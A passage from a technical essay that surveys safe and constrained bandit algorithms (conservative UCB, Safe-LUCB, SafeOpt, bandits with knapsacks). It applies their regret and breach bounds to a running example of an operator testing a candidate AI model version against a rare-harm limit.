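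Chen and colleagues' algorithm for such problems keeps every setting that might be safe and uses the one with the highest plausible reward. Under mild conditions, its lost reward is of order ln² n, but its total breach can be of order √n, apart from logarithmic factors. If the operator ignores breaches smaller than a fixed amount, the remaining breaches also total at most order ln² n. The algorithm doesn't need to know this amount in advance.

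Other methods divide the loss differently between regret and breaches. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) describes earlier work on bandits that allow breaches in individual rounds. One algorithm had regret of order √n and logarithmic breaches, while another had logarithmic regret and breaches of order √n. Computation is a further obstacle when several settings must be chosen at once. According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025), every earlier method that allowed small breaches had to solve an NP-hard problem, which has no known efficient general solution, to choose its next action. The paper uses random sampling to give the first such method that runs in polynomial time.

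### Decisions in several steps

An AI agent that carries out a long task makes many choices, and a harmless choice can lead to a situation in which every option is harmful. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends penalised breaches to such sequences of choices. In the paper's model, each episode has a fixed number of steps, and at each step the learner is in some state and chooses an action. The action's average reward, its average cost and the probabilities of reaching each next state are unknown. The limit applies to each action's average cost, and an action is safe only if it meets the limit and every state it can lead to offers a safe action.

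Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It keeps an action if the action's lowest plausible cost is within the limit and no state the action has been observed to lead to is a dead end, meaning a state where every action has been ruled out. It then chooses the kept action with the highest plausible total reward. The algorithm does not need to be given a safe course of action in advance, but one must exist.

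The algorithm may breach the safety limit while it explores, and Zuo and colleagues bound the sum of the excesses. Steps below the limit do not offset steps above it. Over K episodes, the total excess is at most of order √K, apart from logarithmic factors. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total grows no faster than a power of ln K. When the learner reaches a dead end, the algorithm ignores the limit and picks the action with the highest plausible reward. The total excess from these steps stays below a fixed number however many episodes follow, because each run of them begins with a transition the learner had never seen.

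Regret can also be of order √K, even for fixed rates. It grows only with powers of ln K if all safe policies have completely predictable total rewards. Unlike the measure of Chen and colleagues, this regret lets gains from unsafe actions offset losses elsewhere. In a simulated navigation task with 10,000 episodes, the algorithm's regret was about −2,400, below the zero of a perfect policy, but its total excess cost was about 1,400. Without such offsets, its regret was also about 1,400, compared with 2,600 for an earlier algorithm.

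In another experiment, one first action earned more than the alternative but sometimes led to a state in which both available actions were over the limit. When Zuo and colleagues lowered the chance of reaching this state from 40% to 5%, the algorithm used the risky action 932 times on average before rejecting it, up from 117. It still reached the bad state 46.5 times on average, and the total excess cost stayed at 9.29. As in the ratio formula for rare harms, making the harm rarer increased the number of trials but left the total harm about the same.

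However, the algorithm's safety check is poorly suited to harms as rare as those in the running example. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of uses, whatever the harm rate. The margin does not depend on how much the observed costs vary, because a rare high cost may not have occurred yet even if every observed cost is the same. At the 95% confidence level used in the experiments, this check would need more than four billion sessions to reject the candidate, compared with 417,000 for a check based on the KL divergence.

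## When the safety limit applies to an average

A penalty for each breach discourages an operator from using an unsafe version but never forbids it. A limit on the average harm rate does forbid some policies. But the incumbent harms only half as many users as the limit allows, so each session with it leaves some of the permitted harm available for trying the candidate.

The safety limit may apply to an average over time, so that better results in earlier sessions can offset worse results in later ones. It may also apply to an average across the users who could arrive at a given moment, each randomly assigned a version of the system.

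### A floor under total earnings

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagined a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The company has a default arm, its present website, with a known average reward μ0. After every round t, it must satisfy

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t

where α is the share of the default's earnings that the company can afford to lose. The total adds up the true averages of the arms used, so luck in individual results doesn't count. The difference between the two sides is the budget. Each use of the default adds α × μ0 to it, and each use of an arm that earns less than (1 − α) × μ0 reduces it.

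Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. Before each round, calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every alternative's average reward. The default needs no estimate.
2. Find the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, as ordinary UCB would.
3. Work out what the budget would be after using that arm, with pessimistic estimates for all the alternatives used so far and for this one.
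4. If the budget would be zero or more, use the arm. Otherwise, use the default.
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1.

Suppose the default solves 80% of problems and α is 10%, so the average may not fall below 72%. Each session with the default adds 0.08 to the budget. An untested alternative might solve nothing, so one session with it could take away 0.72. At first, the operator can therefore try the alternative in only one session out of ten, after serving the default in the other nine. As the alternative's pessimistic estimate rises, each trial uses up less of the budget, and once the estimate passes 72%, trials add to the budget.

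Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm meets the requirement in every round and its regret is at most

sum over inferior alternatives of (4L/gap + gap) + 2(K + 1) × g0 / (α × μ0) + 6L / (α × μ0) × sum over alternatives of g0 / max(gap, g0 − gap)

Here K is the number of alternatives, g0 is the default's gap, and L is of order ln n if δ is 1/n. The first sum is the ordinary regret from learning, and the other terms are the regret from returning to the default to build up the budget. For a fixed α, regret is still logarithmic.

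The number of extra unsolved problems is inversely proportional to α. If the only alternative solves 90% of problems, the number is 5 + 75L when α is 10% and 50 + 750L when α is 1%. It is zero if the default is the best arm, because g0 is then zero.

A simpler policy uses only the default until the budget can cover the worst losses ordinary UCB might cause, then runs UCB freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(α × μ0), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term containing that factor. In simulations with α at 10%, a default that succeeded half the time, and one better alternative, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB.

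### The price of a small permitted loss

Some added cost is unavoidable in the worst case. For normally distributed results with a variance of 1, and a long enough trial, Wu and colleagues proved that any policy that always meets the requirement has, for some set of rates, a regret of at least

K / (51.5 × α × μ0) or √(Kn) / 7.2, whichever is larger

A rough calculation for one alternative explains the first expression. Suppose the alternative is either better or worse than the default by a small gap. Over n rounds, the company may lose α × μ0 × n in total, so it can use a worse alternative at most α × μ0 × n / gap times. Telling the two cases apart takes about 1/gap² uses. If the gap is below about 1/(α × μ0 × n), the limit doesn't permit that many uses, and the company has to stay mostly with the default. If the alternative is better, the company then loses about gap × n, which can be as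 large as 1/(α × μ0).

The bound holds even if the company has to meet the requirement only at the end of the trial. In practice, the company loses more if it has to meet the requirement at every moment, because it can't explore early and make up the loss later. Wu and colleagues left open a lower bound for fixed rates like the one Lai and Robbins proved for the classical problem.

Regret keeps growing logarithmically only if α stays fixed as n grows. If α shrinks like 1/n, the total permitted loss stays constant and the company can hardly explore. If α shrinks like 1/√n, the added regret can be of order √n.

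Later work improved the guarantee. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, considered a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic as long as the losses stay below a threshold. Rewards in their model depend on known features of each action and user. They proved that the extra loss from being conservative stays below a fixed level however long the trial lasts. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, proved a similar result for actions without such features.

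The added loss from the safety limit stops growing because a successful learner eventually earns enough reward to cover its exploration. Once it mostly uses arms that are better than the default, its surplus over the required total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while its losses from exploring grow more slowly. After some point, the surplus is large enough that the learner no longer needs the default to stay within the limit.

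### A running limit on harm

The same accounting applies to harm. After t sessions, the expected number of people harmed may be at most t/10,000. Each session with the incumbent adds a net 0.00005 to the harm budget. The first session with the candidate might be certain to do harm, which would use up a net 0.9999, so the operator needs to run 19,998 sessions with the incumbent first.

If the operator knew the candidate's true rate of 2 in 10,000, each session with it would take 0.0001 from the budget, and two sessions with the incumbent would offset one with the candidate. But the candidate would never add to the budget itself. In the model of Wu and colleagues, a better arm does, because the company measures reward and safety in the same units. Here the candidate is better at solving problems, but that does nothing to offset the harm. The operator has to keep offsetting it with incumbent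 sessions for as long as it uses the candidate, so the results in which the safety limit adds only a constant loss don't carry over.

The limit also has to refer to expected harm, not actual harm. Du and colleagues guarantee that the reward actually received never falls below the floor, which is possible because their default always gives a known reward. The incumbent's harms are random, however, and using it alone carries a 39% chance of at least one harm in the first 9,999 sessions, which would put the actual rate above 1 in 10,000.

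A limit on the average over time does not restrict how the risk is spread over that time. After 9 million sessions with the incumbent, the budget stands at 450 harms. The operator could then serve the last million users with a version that harms 5.5 in 10,000, more than five times the limit, and still average exactly 1 in 10,000 overall.

"Bandits with knapsacks" are looser still, because they limit only the total. In this model, described by Sankararaman and Slivkins in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (2020), each use of an arm yields a reward and consumes one or more resources, and the player stops when a resource or the time runs out. For example, an operator might allow 1,000 harms over 10 million sessions and close the service if it exceeded that number. Sankararaman and Slivkins proved that regret can be logarithmic if there is only one resource besides time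 and a single arm does as well as the best mixture of arms. If either condition fails, regret is at least of order √n in a wide range of cases. The running example fails the second condition, because the best policy within the limit of 1,000 harms uses both versions. *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) gave an earlier logarithmic bound, but according to Sankararaman and Slivkins, its algorithm needs a quantity the player would not normally know.

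### A lottery for each user

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) applies the limit to the average within each round. Before every round, the learner assigns a probability to each arm and then draws one at random. The expected harm of the draw must be within the limit in every round, so the operator can't save up permitted harm for later. Each user faces the same risk before the draw, which is never above τ.

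The learner needs one arm known to be safe, and the incumbent fills that role. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024), a later paper on limits of this kind, interprets the safe arm as a company's current strategy, whose reward and cost the company already knows.

The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues estimates each arm's reward optimistically and its harm rate pessimistically. It then chooses the lottery with the highest plausible reward among those that would be safe even if the pessimistic estimates were true. With one safety limit, it never needs to mix more than two arms.

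For the incumbent and the candidate, the largest safe share follows from one line of algebra. Let p0 be the incumbent's harm rate, u the highest plausible rate for the candidate, and w the candidate's share of sessions. The lottery is safe if

(1 − w) × p0 + w × u ≤ τ

When u is above τ, solving for w gives

w ≤ (τ − p0) / (u − p0)

The numerator is the limit minus the incumbent's rate, here 0.00005. If the candidate's rate could be anything up to 1, the share is 0.00005/0.99995, or about 1 session in 20,000. As calculated earlier, 299 harmless tests could show that the candidate's rate is at most 1 in 100, which would raise the share to 0.00005/0.00995, or about 1 session in 200.

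When the only consequence of a breach was a penalty, the bound implied serving the candidate in about 417,000 of 10 million sessions. The table shows how long the operator would take to reach that number if the candidate's share of sessions never rose.

| Highest plausible harm rate of the candidate | Largest safe share | Total sessions until the candidate has had 417,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 8.3 billion |
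| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 83 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19 | 7.9 million |
| 2 in 10,000 (the true rate) | 1 in 3 | 1.25 million |

At a million sessions a day, the first row corresponds to almost 23 years and the second to 83 days. The whole horizon of 10 million sessions would last ten days, in which a share of 1 in 200 gives the candidate about 50,000 sessions. Those sessions provide only 1.9 units of evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate is within the limit.

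In the algorithm, however, the share rises as evidence accumulates. Suppose the pessimistic estimate is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, using KL-UCB's threshold of ln n. After the candidate's first 1,000 sessions, if all are harmless, the estimate has fallen from 100% to about 1.6%, and the share has risen to about 1 in 320. Reaching that point takes around 1.5 million sessions in total instead of 20 million. If the observed rate then matches the true one, the candidate reaches 417,000 sessions after a little over 6 million in total, even without prior tests.

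But under a limit on the average, the operator has no reason to stop using the candidate after 417,000 sessions. By the end of the 10 million sessions, the candidate has handled about 1.14 million and harmed roughly 230 people, compared with the 83 that the bound gave when breaches carried a penalty. With more evidence, the operator raises the candidate's share of sessions towards one third instead of dropping the candidate.

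Pacchiano and colleagues' guarantees are much weaker than this calculation when harm is rare. Their regret bound is of order √n times a factor of 1 + 2/(τ − p0), which is 40,001 here, so for 10 million sessions the bound is far larger than the number of sessions. The algorithm's margin of error also doesn't account for how low the harm rate is, so its share would rise much more slowly.

A narrow gap between the safe arm and the limit is still an obstacle. For normally distributed results with a variance of 1, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that any algorithm has a regret of at least 1/(6 × (τ − p0)²) in some cases with four or more arms, if the trial is long enough. In their simulations, regret also rose as they lowered the limit towards the safe arm's cost. Testing alternatives is therefore harder when the incumbent is barely within the limit.

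### Who bears the average

Chen and colleagues object to limits on average harm because a policy can meet such a limit while continuing to give a fixed fraction of people the unsafe arm. In their example, one arm has an average reward of 1/2 and never does harm, and the other has a reward of 1 and always does harm. If the limit on the average harm rate is 10%, the best policy uses the harmful arm in 10% of rounds. Any learner with low regret has to use it about as often. Further learning doesn't prevent this harm, because even the best policy harms a tenth of users.

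The running example has the same structure. An operator with perfect knowledge would serve the candidate in a third of the 10 million sessions, for as long as the service ran. This would solve about 333,000 more problems than using the incumbent throughout. It would also harm 1,000 people instead of 500, which would put the average exactly at the limit.

The objection applies to a total budget of harm and to a lottery. Chen and colleagues add that a running limit on harm, modelled on conservative bandits, would have similar problems. A lottery is fairer than an average over time, because before the draw no one knows who will get the candidate and each user's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. But once the draw assigns someone to the candidate, that person's risk is 2 in 10,000, and other users' low risk doesn't reduce it.

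For some harms, though, it is right to limit the average. Sankararaman and Slivkins give examples such as a seller's stock and an advertiser's budget. The company that Wu and colleagues describe needs enough cash to keep operating, and doesn't care which visitor brought in less. An assistant causes similar pooled costs when it triggers refunds or takes up support staff's time. These costs all come out of one account, so a cheap session makes up for an expensive one.

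A limit on average harm doesn't suit medical advice that puts a user in hospital, because another user's good session doesn't compensate the patient. If a version wastes a few minutes of a regular user's time in one session and saves as much in the next, the same person has both the loss and the gain, so an average over that user's own sessions may be reasonable. An average over all users would still allow one person to lose time repeatedly while others gained.

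### Regret traded against breaches

Under a limit on the average, the best policy may be a mixture. If the best mixture gives the candidate a third of sessions, using the candidate is no longer a mistake in itself, and the operator can keep learning about it without losing reward. But the operator has to find the right share, since too small a share loses reward and too large a share breaks the limit. These errors can add up to order √n over n rounds, as they can when the operator tunes a continuous setting.

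*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* formalizes this tradeoff in a related problem. A film platform recommends titles from several providers and must bring each provider a minimum average revenue across all categories of film. It wants to recommend the best film to each user, but sometimes has to recommend a worse one so that film's provider reaches the minimum. The paper counts the shortfalls in each round and doesn't let later surpluses cancel them, so a policy can't score well by alternating between large breaches and excessive caution.

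The paper compares two algorithms. When the platform uses optimistic estimates for both the reward and the minimum revenue, its regret is of order ln² n but its total breach can be of order √n. When it uses pessimistic estimates for the minimum revenue, the breach is of order ln² n and regret can be of order √n. The pessimistic algorithm requires the minimum revenues to leave some slack, and its guarantee weakens as the slack shrinks.

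No algorithm can keep both regret and breaches small in every case. The paper constructs a problem with three providers and three categories, and proves that for every policy, there is a nearby problem where regret and breaches together are at least of order √n. In the constructed problem itself, every consistent policy also has regret of at least order ln n. In an earlier version without categories, regret could stay below a fixed level, because the platform had to use every provider all the time to meet the minimum revenues, and so kept learning about each one. With several categories, the best policy never uses some providers in some categories, so the platform has to explore those combinations deliberately, which adds the ln n regret.

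The exception is when the best policy already gives every provider more than the minimum, so the limit doesn't bind. The optimistic algorithm then keeps both regret and breaches to order ln² n.

The pessimistic lottery for the candidate illustrates this trade-off. It keeps the average harm within the limit with high probability, but gives the candidate only 1.14 million sessions instead of the 3.33 million that perfect knowledge would allow. As a result, about 220,000 more problems go unsolved.

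### When harms come to light late

All these budgets depend on the operator seeing each harm immediately. Suppose instead that each harm comes to light 100,000 sessions after it occurs, and that the candidate has a third of the traffic. At any moment, the operator doesn't yet know the outcomes of about 33,000 of the candidate's sessions, about seven of which have harmed the user. An operator who counted only reported harms would therefore overestimate the budget.

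Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) call this a "hidden debt" in *Prudent-Banker*. Their setting is harder than Lai and Robbins's because losses need not follow fixed rates and an adversary may choose them in advance. The learner has a trusted baseline policy and aims to keep its total expected loss at most slightly above the baseline's, while also having low regret compared with the best single arm.

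The algorithm mixes the baseline with a learning policy, which starts with a small weight. It doubles this weight only when the results received so far show that the baseline is worse by more than a set threshold, which includes an allowance for results that have not yet arrived. Since the total delay is unknown, the algorithm estimates it. When the actual delay exceeds the estimate, the algorithm raises the estimate and starts again with a small weight.

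Let D be the sum of all the delays, measured in rounds. Hu and colleagues proved that the excess loss over the baseline grows no faster than ln D, and that regret is of order √n + √D, apart from logarithmic factors and a multiplier that depends on the baseline. They also proved that no algorithm with the same protection for the baseline can do much better. If every result arrives 10,000 rounds late, √D is 100 times as large as √n.

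The baseline has to choose at random and give every arm some chance. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Tor Lattimore that rules out a single fixed arm, such as the incumbent, as the baseline in this setting. A learner that never loses more than a constant amount relative to one arm has to use that arm almost all the time, so it can't find out whether another has become better, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to n. If the baseline gave the candidate 1 session in 20,000, the multiplier on regret would be about √20,000, or 141. The guarantee would also protect users only relative to a policy that already exposed some of them to the candidate.

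In simulations with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, the algorithm's loss relative to the baseline stayed bounded whether there were no delays, moderate delays or occasional very long ones. Conservative UCB came slightly closer to the best arm, but only because its default in the test was the best arm.

The conflict between protecting a baseline and learning quickly largely disappears if the learner sees what every arm would have done in each round. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm for that case. Its excess loss over the baseline, which can be a single fixed arm, is at most of order ln² n. When the arms have fixed average losses, its regret is of order ln² n divided by the smallest gap. An investor has this kind of information because the returns of shares they did not buy are public. The operator of an assistant lacks it,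 because replaying a conversation shows what the candidate would have answered but not whether the user would have followed the advice and ended up in hospital.

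## When every trial must be safe

A limit on an average lets the operator offset a risky session with safer ones. If the limit applies to every session, the operator is not allowed to serve the candidate even once when its harm rate is above τ.

Such a limit still applies to the probability of harm rather than to what happens in a given session. A session with a version that harms 2 users in 10,000 breaks the limit even if the user is unharmed, as nearly always happens, while a session with the incumbent stays within it even if the user ends up in hospital. Because an operator can never be certain of a harm rate, researchers usually relax the requirement slightly and ask that every session be safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 5%.

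### The candidate's first session

Suppose the incumbent solves 80% of users' problems and the candidate solves 90%. In a safe world, the candidate harms 0.8 users in 10,000, which is within the limit, so it is the best permitted arm. In an unsafe world, it harms 2 in 10,000. The incumbent is the same in both worlds, and the operator has no evidence about the candidate.

Until the candidate's first session, the record contains only incumbent sessions, whose results have the same distribution in both worlds. The policy applies the same rule to that record, so the probability that it ever serves the candidate is the same in both worlds. In the unsafe world, serving the candidate at all breaks the limit, so this probability can be at most δ. In the safe world, the policy therefore stays with the incumbent for all n sessions with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and loses the gap in each of them:

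regret in the safe world ≥ (1 − δ) × gap × n

With a δ of 5% and 10 million sessions, that is at least 950,000 unsolved problems. The KL divergence does not appear in the formula, because the policy has to decide before it has any evidence. The result would be the same if the candidate in the unsafe world harmed 1.01 users in 10,000 instead of 2. Only information from outside the trial, such as offline tests or advice from someone who knows the candidate, could distinguish the two worlds.

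The Lai–Robbins theorem still holds under this limit, but it covers only consistent policies. A policy that respects the limit is not consistent, because its regret in the safe world is proportional to n. A consistent policy almost certainly breaks the limit. If its regret in the safe world is at most 1,000 unsolved problems, the chance that it never tries the candidate is at most 1,000 / (0.1 × 10 million), or 0.1%. In the unsafe world, it therefore serves the candidate at least once with a probability of at least 99.9%. If breaches are penalized but not forbidden, the same policy can have logarithmic regret.

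It matters whether δ covers the whole trial or each session separately. An operator who may take a 5% risk of a breach in each session could give the candidate a random 5% of sessions. That would be 500,000 sessions, more than the 417,000 that the bound implied under a penalty. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) defines safety round by round, but its method also works with risks that shrink fast enough to add up to a fixed total. In the paper's simulations, the risks added up to 10% over all rounds.

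### A safe start and a link between settings

The incumbent is safe in both worlds, so knowing that it is safe does not solve the operator's problem. The learner still needs a known safe option, however. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a necessary assumption, because the learner has no other way to choose safely in the first rounds. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) also treats keeping every trial safe as attainable only under assumptions of this kind. In both papers, the limit applies to a random mixture of arms, so the learner can give an unknown arm a small probability from the start. If the limit applies to the arm actually used, the learner also needs a link between arms, so that results from a safe arm provide evidence about another arm's harm rate.

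An adjustable setting can provide such a link. Suppose a setting x between 0 and 1 controls how readily the assistant answers medical questions. The operator knows that the assistant harms 0.5 users in 10,000 at x = 0, and that the harm rate changes by at most 0.2 per 10,000 for each 0.1 change in x. The limit of 1 in 10,000 leaves room for another 0.5, so every setting up to 0.25 is safe. If the harm rate measured at x = 0.25 is 0.6 per 10,000, the operator can safely go up to 0.45, then measure again and repeat the calculation.

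These steps are slow when harm is rare. Measuring a rate of 0.6 in 10,000 to within 0.1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 2.3 million sessions. The operator also has to allow for the remaining error, which shortens the next step from 0.2 to 0.15. The guarantee holds only if the harm rate rises no faster than the operator assumed. If it could rise twice as fast, it might already be 1.5 in 10,000 at the first new setting.

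In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this kind of stepping into an algorithm called SafeOpt. They call the problem "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions, so they assume at least one known safe setting, a known maximum rate of change, and a bound on how irregular the unknown function can be. In each round, SafeOpt selects the safe settings that might be the best or whose results might show that further settings are safe, then tries the one whose result is most uncertain.

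Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never uses an unsafe setting and eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach, which may not be the best safe setting overall. If every setting between 0.5 and 0.7 were unsafe, an operator starting from 0 could never get to the safe ones above 0.7, because the steps shrink to nothing as the harm rate approaches the limit. The guarantee also does not bound regret. One of the paper's applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, in which some patterns help patients recover and others hurt them.

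### Safe-LUCB

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, assumed a stronger link and obtained a bound on regret. In their model, an action is a list of numbers, such as the values of several settings. The average loss is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights. The harm is another weighted sum, whose weights the learner could calculate if it knew the first set. The learner observes only the loss, with random noise added, but as it learns the loss weights, it also learns the harm.

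An action in which every number is zero does no harm. The learner also knows an upper bound on the overall size of the weights, so it knows that actions close enough to zero are safe whatever the exact weights are. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts from these:

1. For an opening phase of fixed length, choose actions at random from those that would be safe under any possible weights, and record the losses.
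2. Estimate the weights from all the losses so far, and find the set of weights that the record does not rule out.
3. Keep every action that would be within the limit under all the weights in this set.
4. Among the actions kept, use the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable weights in the set.
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

Safe-LUCB is therefore pessimistic about harm and optimistic about loss. Without a safety limit, an optimistic algorithm always has the best action available, which keeps its regret low. Step 3 of Safe-LUCB can exclude the best action because the record does not yet show that it is safe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety", and the opening phase is meant to limit it.

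How long the opening phase must be depends on how far the best permitted action lies below the limit. If this distance is positive and the learner knows it, a phase with length of order ln n divided by the square of the distance is enough to show that the best action is safe. From then on, Safe-LUCB does as well as an algorithm without a safety limit, and its regret is of order √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

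If the best action is exactly at the limit, no test of finite length can show that it is safe. After m opening rounds, the error in the estimated weights is about 1/√m. The algorithm has to stay about that far below the limit, which loses about 1/√m in every later round. Adding the loss from the opening phase gives a total of order

m + n/√m

This is smallest when m is of order n^(2/3), and regret is then of the same order, again apart from logarithmic factors. For 10 million rounds, n^(2/3) is about 46,000 and √n is about 3,200, though these figures leave out constant factors.

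The worse rate, which Amani and colleagues describe as a worst case, is typical when a safety limit has any effect. If a bolder setting is both more helpful and more harmful, the best permitted setting is exactly at the limit, unless something else, such as the end of the scale, stops the operator from going that far.

They left open whether n^(2/3) could be improved. A year later, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh reported in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) that a modified version of their own algorithm reduces regret in the same setting to order √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

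### When the best option is sure to be safe

The regret of safety is easier to control if the limit is a minimum reward, because the best action then always meets it. In the version Khezeli and Bitar studied, the learner starts with a baseline arm and a lower bound on that arm's average reward. Every later arm must yield at least a threshold set somewhat below that bound. The difference is the exploration budget for each round, but unlike the budget in conservative bandits, it does not carry over to the next round.

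The algorithm first explores by blending the baseline with a random arm. In a clinical trial, this could mean giving every patient a combination of mostly the established treatment and a little of the unknown one. No patient would receive the unknown treatment at full strength, as some would if treatments were assigned by lottery. In the paper's simulation, the threshold was 80% of the baseline's reward, which allowed the random arm to make up 22.4% of the blend. As evidence accumulates, the algorithm switches to the arm that looks best whenever a pessimistic estimate of that arm's reward is above the threshold. The algorithm's regret is of order √n × ln n.

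In 250 simulated trials, the algorithm never broke the limit, while a conservative bandit algorithm, which limits only the running total, broke it early. The stricter algorithm's regret grew faster at first, then more slowly as the algorithm learned which arms were safe. Moradipari and colleagues, whose main results concern the same kind of limit, showed that a learner needs to fall back on the baseline only on the order of ln n times, compared with √n in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis.

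Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, returned to a limit on harm that is separate from reward. They assume the learner can scale any available action down towards zero, as a doctor can lower the dose of a combination of drugs without changing its proportions. Their algorithm picks the proportions using optimistic estimates of both reward and harm, then lowers the dose until even a pessimistic estimate of the harm is within the limit.

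The regret is again of order √n, apart from logarithmic factors. However, if the best proportions are better than all others by a fixed gap, the algorithm picks the wrong ones at most on the order of ln² n times. The number of wrong choices between combinations therefore still grows almost logarithmically, and the larger loss comes from finding the right dose.

### Finding the exact limit

Chen and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when the learner does not know where the limit lies. Their example, described earlier, has a single setting between 0 and 1. The learner does not know how fast harm rises with the setting, and that rate determines whether the best permitted value is slightly above or slightly below 1/2.

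Chen and colleagues designed the example to be easy in every other respect. Apart from the best setting, only the two ends of the scale could be optimal under a different limit. Setting 0 earns at least 0.4 less than the best setting, and setting 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. A learner who knew how fast harm rises could easily tell these settings apart and keep regret to order ln² n. But a learner who does not know this can locate the limit only to within about 1/√t after t rounds, so the lost reward or excess harm adds up to order √n.

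In the classical problem, regret reaches order √n only when the gaps between the arms shrink as n grows. Here the gaps between the three settings stay large however long the trial lasts. An algorithm that never breaks the limit must incur the whole loss as regret.

It may also lose much more than √n. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* lists guarantees for algorithms that start from a known safe action and never break the limit. Their regret bounds include the factor

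1 + (reward lost by using the safe action) / (distance of the safe action from the limit)

If an operator started from a setting that solved 10% fewer problems than the best one and was 0.5 harms per 10,000 below the limit, this factor would be 2,001. Multiplying it by √n for 10 million sessions gives over 6 million unsolved problems, although keeping the starting setting throughout would leave only 1 million more unsolved than the best one. The guarantee is therefore useless for harms this rare. Algorithms that are allowed to break the limit while learning can avoid the factor.

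An algorithm can also avoid regret of order √n by accepting breaches of the safety limit that total up to order √n, as the doubly optimistic algorithm of Chen and colleagues does. Ignoring breaches below some tolerance reduces that total to order ln² n, though the bound grows in proportion to 1/tolerance. A pessimistic algorithm gains much less from the same tolerance, because it still spends a long time close to its safe starting point.

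Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated problem with two settings and 10,000 rounds, averaging over 30 runs. The pessimistic algorithm never broke the limit but lost over 7,000 of the 20,000 units of reward available. On average, it caused only about 40% of the permitted harm. The optimistic algorithm lost no reward, but it exceeded the harm limit by a total of about 800. The limit was 0.5 per round, so the average excess was 16%.

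### Does a small breach matter?

Chen and colleagues defend the optimistic approach on practical grounds. In a drug trial, the limit may be a certain drop in a patient's liver-function score, and a slightly larger drop has nearly the same effect on health. Engineers likewise build machines with wide safety margins. The limit applies to the average drop, and even a permitted dose sometimes causes serious side effects, so a dose whose average drop is slightly over the limit should not cause many more.

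Researchers who allow no breaches cite different examples. Khezeli and Bitar argue that it is unethical to prescribe a treatment that may worsen a patient's health. Amani and colleagues point to power grids, whose operating limits apply at every moment. Sui and colleagues mention robots that could damage themselves while trying out new controls.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens just beyond the limit. A version of the assistant that harms 1.1 users in 10,000 is hardly more dangerous to any one user than one at the limit, and an operator who chose 1 in 10,000 because it is a round number has little reason to treat the two differently. Over 10 million sessions, however, the difference amounts to 100 more people harmed. If the limit instead marks a real threshold, such as the load at which a power line fails, even a small breach may cause all the damage the limit was meant to prevent.

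But the practical defence covers only small breaches, and optimistic algorithms also make large ones. Before there are any data, any setting might be safe, so the algorithm may start with the most harmful one. Chen and colleagues accept occasional large breaches as tolerable for a system's long-run operation, but their point about slightly larger drops in a health score does not support accepting large ones. A stricter limit would not help either, because without data the most harmful setting might satisfy that limit too.

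They also ask whether a learner could start boldly, gather information quickly, and make up for the breaches by being cautious later. By their own measure it could not, because safe rounds never reduce the total breach. Starting cautiously and allowing small breaches near the limit would fit their argument better.

The pessimistic guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, and only if the assumed link between settings is correct. If harm rises faster than the assumption allows, a pessimistic algorithm can far exceed the limit while its calculations still show that it is safe. Even when the guarantee holds, limiting each person's risk to 1 in 10,000 allows up to 1,000 people to be harmed in 10 million sessions.

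### Versions and settings

An operator choosing between separate versions doesn't have to locate the limit exactly. For a finite list of actions, Chen and colleagues proved that a version of their algorithm keeps both regret and total breach, counting even small breaches, to order ln² n. But separate versions usually lack the link that makes safe exploration possible, so the two-world argument applies in full. The operator could infer from the incumbent's record that the candidate is safe only if they knew that retraining could at most double the harm rate. Developers have no general basis for such a guarantee, and some kinds of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive OpenAI models.

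Offline tests can provide the missing evidence about a candidate's safety. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of ever serving a candidate just over the limit, but at least a 90% chance of serving one that is safe. Because offline sessions are the only evidence about the candidate before its first live session, the inequality of Garivier and colleagues gives the minimum number of representative offline sessions needed.

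| Harm rate of the safe candidate, per 10,000 sessions | Minimum number of offline sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 155,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 million |

These figures do not depend on the number of live sessions, because δ is fixed and the tests are used for only one decision, whether to start. The figures would be higher if the tests were biased.

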